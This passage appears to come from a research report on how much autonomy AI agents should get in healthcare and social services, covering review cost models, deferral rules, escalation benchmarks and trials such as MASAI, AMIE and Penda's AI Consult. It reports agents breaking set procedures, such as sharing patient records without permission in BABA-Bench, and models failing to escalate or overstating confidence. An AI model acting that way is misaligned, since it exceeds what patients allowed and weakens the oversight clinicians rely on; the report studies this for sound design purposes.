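Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. They give only general advice on choosing a level, suggesting, for example, that users act as operators in high-stakes expert work and as approvers for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, criticise this scale for lacking a decision procedure and supply one from their work at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which limits the autonomy they could grant it. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it is not, consider a lower level, so a very capable agent may get less autonomy than a crude one with a harmless job. If the risk is unacceptable even with a person directing every task, the company should redesign the agent before using it.

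Zheng and colleagues leave the judgment of acceptable risk to whatever questionnaire an organisation already has. Canada's federal government has one for decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* requires departments to answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more human involvement in the decisions. Under the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid them by adding someone to approve everything. But the Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so on questions about risk, an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

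Severity is the most obvious criterion. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm from a mistake could be, with administrative work at the bottom and direct or time-critical interventions at the top. That order underrates administrative work that can do serious harm, such as setting a disabled man's home-care hours. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* avoids this problem by rating impact separately from autonomy. It notes that equally autonomous tools could produce an internal summary and an explanation of consent for trial participants, but that the two would need very different controls.

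*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. This reasoning applies less well to decisions about people. An agent can cancel an appointment it booked by mistake, but the Australian government's refunds could not undo the hunger and suicides that followed Robodebt. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) acknowledges that an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone does not depend on who authorised it. Having a nurse approve an irreversible injection makes it safer only if she would notice that the injection was wrong.

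The level of autonomy should also depend on whether anyone can check the result independently of the agent. A second program can recalculate a child's dose from their weight, and blood pressure readings show within weeks whether a new dose of medication is working. But when an agency takes a child into care, nobody can observe how the child would have fared at home. Even years of such decisions may therefore reveal little about how well an agent makes them.

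If an action must happen before a competent person could review it, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves a choice between letting the system act without approval and not automating the action. Festor and colleagues describe prototypes that control sedation or blood pressure during surgery. An anaesthetist sets the target, watches continuously and can take over, which protects the patient better than approving each tiny adjustment would.

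Lists of criteria from engineering tend to leave out how much people disagree about the values involved. An organisation could measure this disagreement by giving the same cases to several professionals and comparing their answers, but it would also need to ask patients or clients. In Chung and colleagues' example of Alex, the teenager with kidney disease, the clinician wanted to reduce long-term risk, the parent wanted safety and obedience to the diet, and Alex wanted a normal life. A panel of kidney specialists might all have agreed on the diet without noticing any conflict.

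### An illustrative model of when review pays

A simple model can combine several of these criteria. The numbers used here are invented for illustration, and all losses are in the same arbitrary units. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and H the harm of an error. Reviewing every case then prevents an average harm of e·d·H per case.

Against this, each review costs r in staff time and w in delay. The reviewer also overturns a share f of the agent's correct outputs, and each such reversal does harm K. Since correct outputs make up 1 − e of the total, review pays when

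e·d·H > r + w + (1 − e)·f·K

Suppose the agent errs in 2 percent of cases and each error does 5,000 units of harm. Each review takes time equivalent to 10 units of harm and causes a delay equivalent to 5. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct outputs, doing 1,000 units of harm each time. The right side is then 10 + 5 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 24.8. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × 5,000 = 40 units of harm per case, so review is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 20 percent prevents only 20 units, and patients would be better off without the review. The break-even catch rate is just under 25 percent.

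Review is harder to justify when the agent is more accurate. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent and nothing else changes, the reviewer has to catch 99.8 percent of errors for review to be worthwhile. If each error also does ten times as much harm, catching about 10 percent is enough. An accurate agent might therefore renew a routine prescription alone but still need approval to prescribe a drug that can kill, even if the reviewer is fairly poor at catching errors.

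However, the reviewer's catch rate can vary. Hotline workers and physicians differed greatly in how well they spotted a machine's errors, and the same person may do worse as requests increase. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "approve" by reflex. Sending reviewers fewer and riskier cases could raise d if the system can tell which cases are riskier.

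The model also adds together the agency's spending on reviewers and the harm from errors, which falls mostly on clients. An agency that counted only its own spending would set H far too low and conclude that review is rarely worthwhile.

### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Using the model requires counting the agent's errors, and for a value-laden decision that means choosing whose values define an error. The two child protection agencies with decision thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 would count differently. Suppose an agent uses 0.5 and recommends no visit to any family below it, while a reviewer who believes in 0.2 sends a social worker to every family scored between the two. Out of 100 calls, ten fall in that range. With the same values of K and H as before, the agency that uses 0.5 would record ten correct decisions overturned, a loss of 10,000 units, while the agency that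 uses 0.2 would record ten errors caught, a gain of 50,000. Both would be describing the reviewer's behaviour accurately, and observing the reviewer for another year would not resolve their disagreement.

Doctors face this problem even when everyone wants the patient to live. Festor and colleagues are developing a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They explain that this treatment has no gold standard and that its goals can conflict. Large volumes of fluid may help the heart pump more blood now but increase the risk of kidney failure later. Whether a dose was an error depends on how one weighs those effects and when one assesses the patient.

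Having an agent side with the majority of physicians doesn't solve this, because in nearly half of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, at least three in ten would still think the agent was wrong.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person gives the agent more and more help until it passes a chosen accuracy threshold. The amount of help determines the agent's level of autonomy. This works for tasks with an answer key, but for decisions about a third course of chemotherapy, the testers would first have to decide whether to judge answers by survival or by time at home.

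An institution can choose a standard openly, for example by writing down how many needless referrals it will tolerate to avoid one missed emergency. The model then works, but only for people who accept that standard. When the decision belongs to a competent patient, asking her is the better check.

### The case for keeping contested decisions with people

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. If people cannot agree on what counts as an error, there is no agreed way to demonstrate reliability. A long record of decisions that nobody reversed could mean that the agent chose well, or that those who disagreed had no power to object. This is a good reason to keep contested decisions with a person whom the patient can question or the public can hold to account.

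Chung and colleagues expect clinicians and patients to keep the final say, and the agent's autonomy to vary with the task and the patient's stage of development. For example, a 16-year-old may be ready to take over some decisions from a parent. Ranisch and Salloch note that humans may still need to make the decision, using the agent as a supporting tool, in complex cases, rare diseases and situations that call for nuanced judgment.

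Yet someone who merely approves a finished recommendation may not weigh the values at all. If a person is meant to weigh them, the agent should stop before making a recommendation. In the chemotherapy case, it could collect the scans, estimate survival and days in hospital for each option, and leave the options unranked for the oncologist and patient to discuss. This follows Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in automating the early stages more than the choice itself. It takes more of the oncologist's time than approving a recommendation would, and many services do not have that time.

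### The case that scarce care justifies more autonomy

Nearly half of US adults, about 120 million people, have high blood pressure, and PHTI reports that only one in four has it under control. Effective drugs exist and are generally cheap, but many patients lack someone to check their readings and adjust the dose often enough. Participants in the workshop behind PHTI's report therefore wanted to compare AI with the care that local patients get, which for some is none. They argued that comparing it with ideal care could deny help to the people who most need it.

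*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues that always requiring a human limits the efficiency AI could bring and places demands on stretched services. It also notes that there is little evidence that purely supportive AI improves performance overall. The cost model can represent the scarcity of reviewers' time by setting r to the benefit a reviewer would otherwise have produced in that time. If those minutes would have given another patient 50 units of benefit, r rises from 10 to 50 and the right side from 24.8 to 64.8, so review is no longer worthwhile, even with a reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors.

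The direct evidence for high autonomy is weaker than the argument based on need. PHTI believes evidence is building for its Levels 3 and 4, but the randomised trials it cites tested tools at Levels 1 and 2. Its Level 3 evidence includes a trial of automated lifestyle coaching that had no control group, and PHTI describes Level 4 as hypothetical. Developers and investors attended the workshop alongside health systems, insurers and academics, and its rules kept their individual positions confidential.

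The participants also disagreed about whom to serve first. Patients at low risk are the safer starting point, but those with serious illness or little access to care could gain more. Some thought that poorly funded health systems might accept less evidence before using agents where the alternative was clearly worse. That could help patients who now get no care, but it could also mean that poor patients get the least-tested agents. A government could also cut staff, then cite the shortage as a reason to remove human oversight of the agents.

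The argument for autonomy is strongest where people agree on the goal and can check the result, as they usually can with blood pressure. It may also apply to monitoring. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, 73 percent of a small panel of data scientists concluded that AI could eventually monitor intensive-care patients' data without human help, and all but one saw no social or ethical objection. That is little evidence on whether a machine should decide when to stop life support. A shortage of oncologists is also no basis for deciding whether a patient should spend her last months on chemotherapy, but an agent that took over the paperwork could give her oncologist time to ask her.

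In benefits work, scarcity justifies automatic approvals better than automatic refusals. A claimant who has waited six weeks for money gains a great deal from having a clear claim granted overnight, but very little from an equally fast refusal. An agency could let the agent grant claims alone and send every proposed refusal to an officer. The agency would have to bear the cost of mistaken grants, because a family that has spent the money on rent may be no more able to repay it than the Dutch parents were.

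## Can a system tell which cases to hand to a professional?

If professionals do not have time to review every case, an agency could let the agent choose which cases to hand to them instead of deciding itself. This is called deferral, or escalation. It lets professionals spend their time on the doubtful cases, provided the agent can identify them.

### The cost of asking

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. The machine should pass a character to a person when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for AI agents. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of asking. The agent should defer when

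(1 − p)E > A, which rearranges to p < 1 − A/E.

If an error is ten times as bad as the burden of asking a professional, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. That burden includes the reviewer's time and the delay, which the earlier model of when review is worthwhile counted separately.

This version of the rule treats the professional as always right. A later method, learning to defer, also estimates where the professional tends to err. If q is the probability that the professional is right, the system should defer when (1 − p)E > A + (1 − q)E.

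The difference shows up in three invented X-rays of possibly broken wrists. An error costs 100 units and asking a doctor costs 10.

| X-ray | Machine's error risk | Doctor's error risk | Expected cost if the machine decides | Cost of asking under Chow's rule | Cost of asking, counting the doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious break | 2% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Child's wrist, where normal growth can look like a break | 20% | 5% | 20 | 10 | 15 |
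| Faint line of a kind doctors often misjudge | 20% | 40% | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Both methods leave the obvious break to the machine and send the child's wrist to the doctor. Chow's rule also sends the faint line to the doctor, who would get it wrong twice as often as the machine, while learning to defer leaves that case to the machine.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training needs only samples of the expert's decisions. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind published CoDoC, which adds deferral to existing diagnostic software without retraining it. CoDoC uses past cases to learn the confidence scores at which clinicians did better than the software. In a test that used old British mammograms and affected no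 one's care, it gave 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual two readers and missed no more cancers.

Learned deferral has to keep up with staff changes, since a system fitted to last year's triage nurses may misjudge this year's. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem. Learned deferral also needs past cases with a known right answer. A biopsy can provide that answer for a mammogram, but there is no comparable test for a decision to take a child into care.

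### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest clinical evidence on sorting cases by machine comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI.

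Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. The software failed for 342 women, whose images went to two radiologists as usual. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

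The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000), and the rate of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The result is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, so it meets the trial's standard of being at most 20 percent worse but does not establish that AI reduces them. *Augmentation or erosion?*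 points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI is good evidence for sorting the images and marking them together, but it cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have missed. The sorting was also simpler than learned deferral, because it assigned a second reader using a fixed cut-off on estimated cancer risk, with no model of the radiologists' mistakes. The trial provides no evidence for leaving low-scoring images unread.

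### Do language models defer when they should?

The mammography software gives a score that its makers can calibrate against thousands of biopsies, but a language-model agent usually has to judge from its own output whether a case is beyond its ability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of conditions. The models also differed greatly in when they escalated. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to act if the figure was above about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to escalate unless it was above about 91 percent.

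Training can correct part of this. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, one small model made nearly perfect escalation decisions, but only when the prompt gave the likely accuracy. Without that figure, it made up its own and was right about 84 percent of the time. Teaching a model the calculation is much easier than getting a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

In medicine, models often answer when they should not. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, gave models medical examination questions, some with essential details removed. Adding an explicit option to abstain increased safe abstention far more than removing the details did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared physicians and models as graders of clinical answers.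 Physicians declined to grade more often as the questions got harder, while the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never declined.

The facts can also change during a task, which makes it harder for an agent to decide when to escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 synthetic cases. In one, a patient requests a routine refill. The agent should handle it if the record is complete, ask a question if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports symptoms of an overactive thyroid. The five models tested were small, with at most 9.7 billion parameters. The best chose correctly in 97 percent of the straightforward cases but missed 32 percent of the escalations it should have made. The worst missed 97 percent of them. Needless escalations were rare, at 2 percent or less.

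The models' stated confidence was no use for deciding when to escalate, because it averaged between 83 and 95 percent and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Simple rules that looked for contradictions, missing facts and warning symptoms cut missed escalations to between 12 and 24 percent, but needlessly escalated 7 to 17 percent of the other cases. The rules also depended on particular phrases. When Zheng, Yao and colleagues reworded 30 of these, the rules recognised none of them. A clinic could not rely on such rules, since patients describe symptoms in their own words. A single researcher decided which actions counted as correct, without checking them with clinicians.

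Leading models do better. Amazon's *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 simulated patient conversations each. The four strongest handled triage adequately in 76 to 88 percent of conversations, and the weakest in 32 percent. A common failure was carrying out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without asking how ill the patient was. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the judges, which may have favoured them. However, clinicians also scored a sample, and their scores were mostly within one point of the judges' on a five-point scale.

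*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how often three models misjudged the urgency of questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. All three recommended too much urgency at similar rates, between 5 and 7 percent. In high-risk cases, the rates of too little urgency rose to 8, 16 and 22 percent, respectively.

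### How the test affects the error rate

These percentages depend on what the testers count as a miss. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B referred all 100 emergency patients, but 77 of the referrals were for the same day instead of immediately. That delay can kill someone with meningitis, yet the model would have got full marks on a measure that only checked for a referral.

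Needless escalation is just as hard to count. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home. The agent rated 22.5 percent of 467 readings as more urgent than the majority of human raters did, and 8.1 percent as less urgent. Two physicians then re-examined the 17 readings where the agent's rating was furthest above the majority's. One physician agreed with the majority on two of them, and the other on one.

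The best-known dispute is over *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's service missed more than half of the emergencies. Asthma, one of only two conditions in the four emergency cases, accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service also told 83 of 128 people who could have stayed at home to seek care they did not need, usually an ordinary doctor's appointment.

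In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the cases on six leading models, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergencies, the models recommended less than immediate emergency care in 17 percent of answers when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test. The figure was 50 percent when patients' messages were in everyday language and the models answered in prose, but 21 percent when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

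Every prose answer counted as a miss advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day. Across all cases, 60 percent of the prose answers were conditional, for example telling a patient with diabetes to go to hospital if a blood sugar reading was high. A nurse on a telephone line might well do the same. Such advice is safe if the patient takes the reading and acts on it, but a test that ends after one message cannot measure whether the patient does so.

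### When the choice belongs to someone else

The tests so far measure whether a system hands over cases it is likely to get wrong. A value-laden case may need handing over even when the system has all the facts right. For example, an agent that hands over cases only when its confidence is low will not hand over a decision about a third course of chemotherapy if it is nearly certain what the treatment would do, even though the choice is still the patient's.

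Nor does a model's inconsistency reveal that a question is contested, as Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas showed.

Agents also make this mistake when they act. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 leading models as patient advocates dealing with insurers, clinics and pharmacies. The agents had to follow set procedures, such as getting permission before sharing the patient's records. In 254 (28 percent) of the 921 runs that achieved everything the patient needed, the agent broke at least one of these procedures. Not all of these breaches concerned consent, but a check of outcomes alone would have missed them all. Software outside the model could block the sharing of records until the patient agrees, however confident the model is.

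The simplest value-based trigger is the type of decision. *PatientAgentBench* instructs agents not to give a definitive diagnosis or to stop a medicine without a clinician's approval. A child protection agency could similarly reserve every removal from home for a social worker. Such a rule can apply even when the agent doesn't notice that a case is difficult, but someone still has to classify the request correctly. What looks like a request to book an appointment may really be a report of chest pain.

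An agency can also check whether a disagreement about values would change the decision. For the two child protection agencies with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, the decision differs only for families scored between those thresholds. An agent should hand those cases to a person even if the scores are exactly right. Somebody still has to decide which thresholds count as reasonable, and the check works only for values that a threshold can express.

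*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a form of learning to defer in which the model makes no recommendation where experts appear to agree consistently, and advises in the remaining cases. This is sensible if the experts' agreement reflects knowledge that is missing from the data. But if experts disagree because their values differ, the model would advise in the cases where its authority is weakest.

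Another possible trigger is a conflict between a patient's stated wishes and a guideline. If the oncology patient's recorded preference is to be at home, and the guideline recommends more chemotherapy, the agent should stop and raise the conflict. This fails when nobody has recorded a preference, so the agent would have to ask first. Alex, the teenager, never told the clinic how hard his diet was for him. The agent should also send the case to whoever has the right to decide. Sending a competent patient's refusal to a doctor for approval would treat her choice as an error, when the doctor's job is to make sure she understands it.

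Disagreement within a family could also be a trigger, as when S's husband and parents differed over what she would have wanted. An agent that hears from only one relative will miss the disagreement and may be swayed by that relative. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when a case mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13 percent of borderline cases, compared with 3 percent otherwise. In child protection, where the interests of parents and children often conflict, this trigger would send so many cases to professionals that the agency might as well reserve all decisions of that type for them.

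*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) suggests that agents could flag actions that may be unfair or unacceptable and alert the relevant people before a risky decision. It acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and institutions, so someone has to specify what an agent should flag. It also argues that the person alerted needs the information, the authority and a procedure to act on the warning. Most clinicians in the survey about children on life support had no such procedure for disagreements with the family, so even if an agent correctly escalated a disagreement, the people it alerted would often have no agreed way to resolve it.

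## How do agents perform when a professional keeps the decision?

An agent that escalates its doubtful cases still decides the others alone. Many services would rather have a professional decide every case and use software for some of the supporting work. Researchers have studied three such arrangements built on language models. Of the systems in the table, only AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, is fully an agent, because the others give warnings or write drafts but take no action.

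| | Guardrailed AMIE | AI Consult in Kenya | Transcription tools in British councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to the patient or client | The agent | The clinician | The social worker |
| Who writes the notes | The agent | The clinician | The software, from a recording |
| Who first drafts a plan | The agent | The clinician | The social worker |
| What the software does next | Waits for approval | Warns of possible errors | Nothing |
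| What the professional does | Edits and approves the draft, or arranges a consultation | Changes the plan or keeps it | Checks the notes and decides from them |

### A physician approves the agent's draft

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks patients about their symptoms by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that leaves all individual advice to a physician, who can review the case whenever she has time.

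One part of the system takes the history, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A separate guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. A third part drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees the conversation, note and message side by side, and can edit the note and message before sending the message or arranging a consultation. This arrangement keeps a human in the loop and is at Level I of the American Medical Association's billing codes.

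In a test of the system, actors played each of 60 scripted patients three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Experienced physicians then reviewed every draft without knowing who or what had written it, and another group of physicians rated the results.

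AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of cases, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the physicians. It also asked about more of the warning symptoms in the scripts. It gave no individual advice in 90 percent of its conversations, while the physicians gave none in 72 percent. But it isn't always clear what counts as individual advice. Three people who labelled replies from 100 earlier AMIE conversations agreed only 80 percent of the time on which ones contained it.

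The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they normally give advice during a consultation and had no training in this format. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

More surprisingly, the reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE's drafts may have left less room for improvement, and the reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what was best. The reviewers also made useful changes that a diagnostic score doesn't measure, such as correcting invented details and improving follow-up plans. Still, review can do harm by overturning good output, as in the earlier model of when review is worthwhile.

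Reviewing a case took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. But the reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. They also wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

Every script had a known answer. An oncologist using this system for a choice like a third course of chemotherapy could read the conversation but would not have heard any hesitation from the patient.

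### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as points to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched each conversation live, could stop it, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient and decided on the care.

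The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, though they made clarifying remarks or corrections in three. AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. Physicians who compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans, without being sure of their source, found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

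The diagnostic figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. The clinicians were supposed to receive its list before they saw the patient, and for 52 of the 98 patients no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect the list's influence on the clinician. Several supervisors worried about this kind of anchoring.

In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75 percent and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57 percent. A service that relied on clinicians to catch AMIE's mistakes would have had no such check in those 16 cases.

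The study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental-health complaints and people without a computer. Having a physician watch every conversation cannot save much physician time, so the study is better evidence about safety under close supervision than about a service a clinic could afford to run. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes Google's nationwide randomised study with the US provider Included Health as ongoing.

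### The clinician decides and the software warns

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but may still leave the plan unchanged.

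Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the record check right. It first considered checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Those officers handled 20,589 visits, and their colleagues handled 18,990 without it. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. After an initial month, officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29 percent of visits with AI Consult had diagnostic errors, compared with about 35 percent without it, and that just under 50 percent had treatment errors, compared with about 57 percent.

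During that first month the alerts had made little difference. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently so that Penda could compare the groups. Penda then had respected officers coach their colleagues, and showed each officer how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors had been only 4 percent in the first month, which could have been chance. Coaching may not explain all of the later improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts.

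Ranking officers by unresolved alerts could also encourage automation bias, because it rewards them for following an alert whether or not the alert is right. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally good, but in a service with worse alerts, the same incentives could spread mistakes.

The physicians who rated these visits saw only the notes, so an alert could have raised a rating by prompting an officer to write down a question she had already asked, without improving the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

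### Did patients do better?

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

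Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the result is compatible with 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Physicians again rated the notes from officers with the tool as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

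Fourteen days is also a short time to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the visit would then have counted as a success on the trial's main measure.

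Another explanation is that officers often did not follow the advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody offered extra incentives to use the tool.

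The comparison group may also have benefited indirectly from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and in that study officers with AI Consult had gradually learned to avoid triggering red alerts. Any of those officers who joined the comparison group could have kept those habits.

These officers kept firm control of the decision because they saw the patient themselves and the software only commented on what they had written. Some alerts could still influence the plan early, such as those flagging missing vital signs before the officer had made a diagnosis. Seeing the patient helps an officer recognise some of the software's errors, but the software's good advice is useful only if a busy officer is willing to act on it.

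### The software writes the record

In social work, language models more often write the notes that someone uses to make a decision. AI transcription tools record a conversation and turn it into case notes or a draft assessment. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 English and Scottish councils. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social-care law, the 39 included managers.

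Many of the social workers said the tools saved them time, and Imogen Parker of the institute believes they could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*). But these savings are self-reported, and they depend on how carefully social workers check the drafts. If an assessment takes an hour to write and the software drafts it in two minutes, a social worker saves 58 minutes by signing the draft unread, but only 30 minutes after spending 28 minutes checking it. A council that judges the tool by time saved will therefore see better results when staff check less carefully.

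Eichler reports that councils tend to put efficiency ahead of the effects on people when they evaluate the tools. Financial pressure and staff shortages are among the reasons councils buy the tools, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accept full responsibility for what AI tools produce, but differ widely over how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" should do. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School found that members of the public were fairly happy with a digital scribe if a human checks its output, but strongly opposed to one without a human in the loop, especially in social care.

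### How a summary shapes a human decision

The mother in the neglect report tells the social worker that her sister normally minds the children in the evenings but has cancelled twice since starting a new job, and both times the mother had to go to work. The software's draft reads, "Mother confirms leaving children alone in the evenings." That is accurate, but it leaves out the sister, the job and how rarely it happened.

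A manager might investigate a family if she puts the probability of serious harm above 0.2. She might estimate it at 0.15 after hearing the mother's whole account, but at 0.3 after reading only the draft. With only the draft, she investigates because of what was left out, even though she applied her own values and made the decision herself.

Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* makes a similar argument about the tools doctors use. The researchers compare these tools more to another clinician in the room than to a stenographer, because they select, filter and rephrase what people say.

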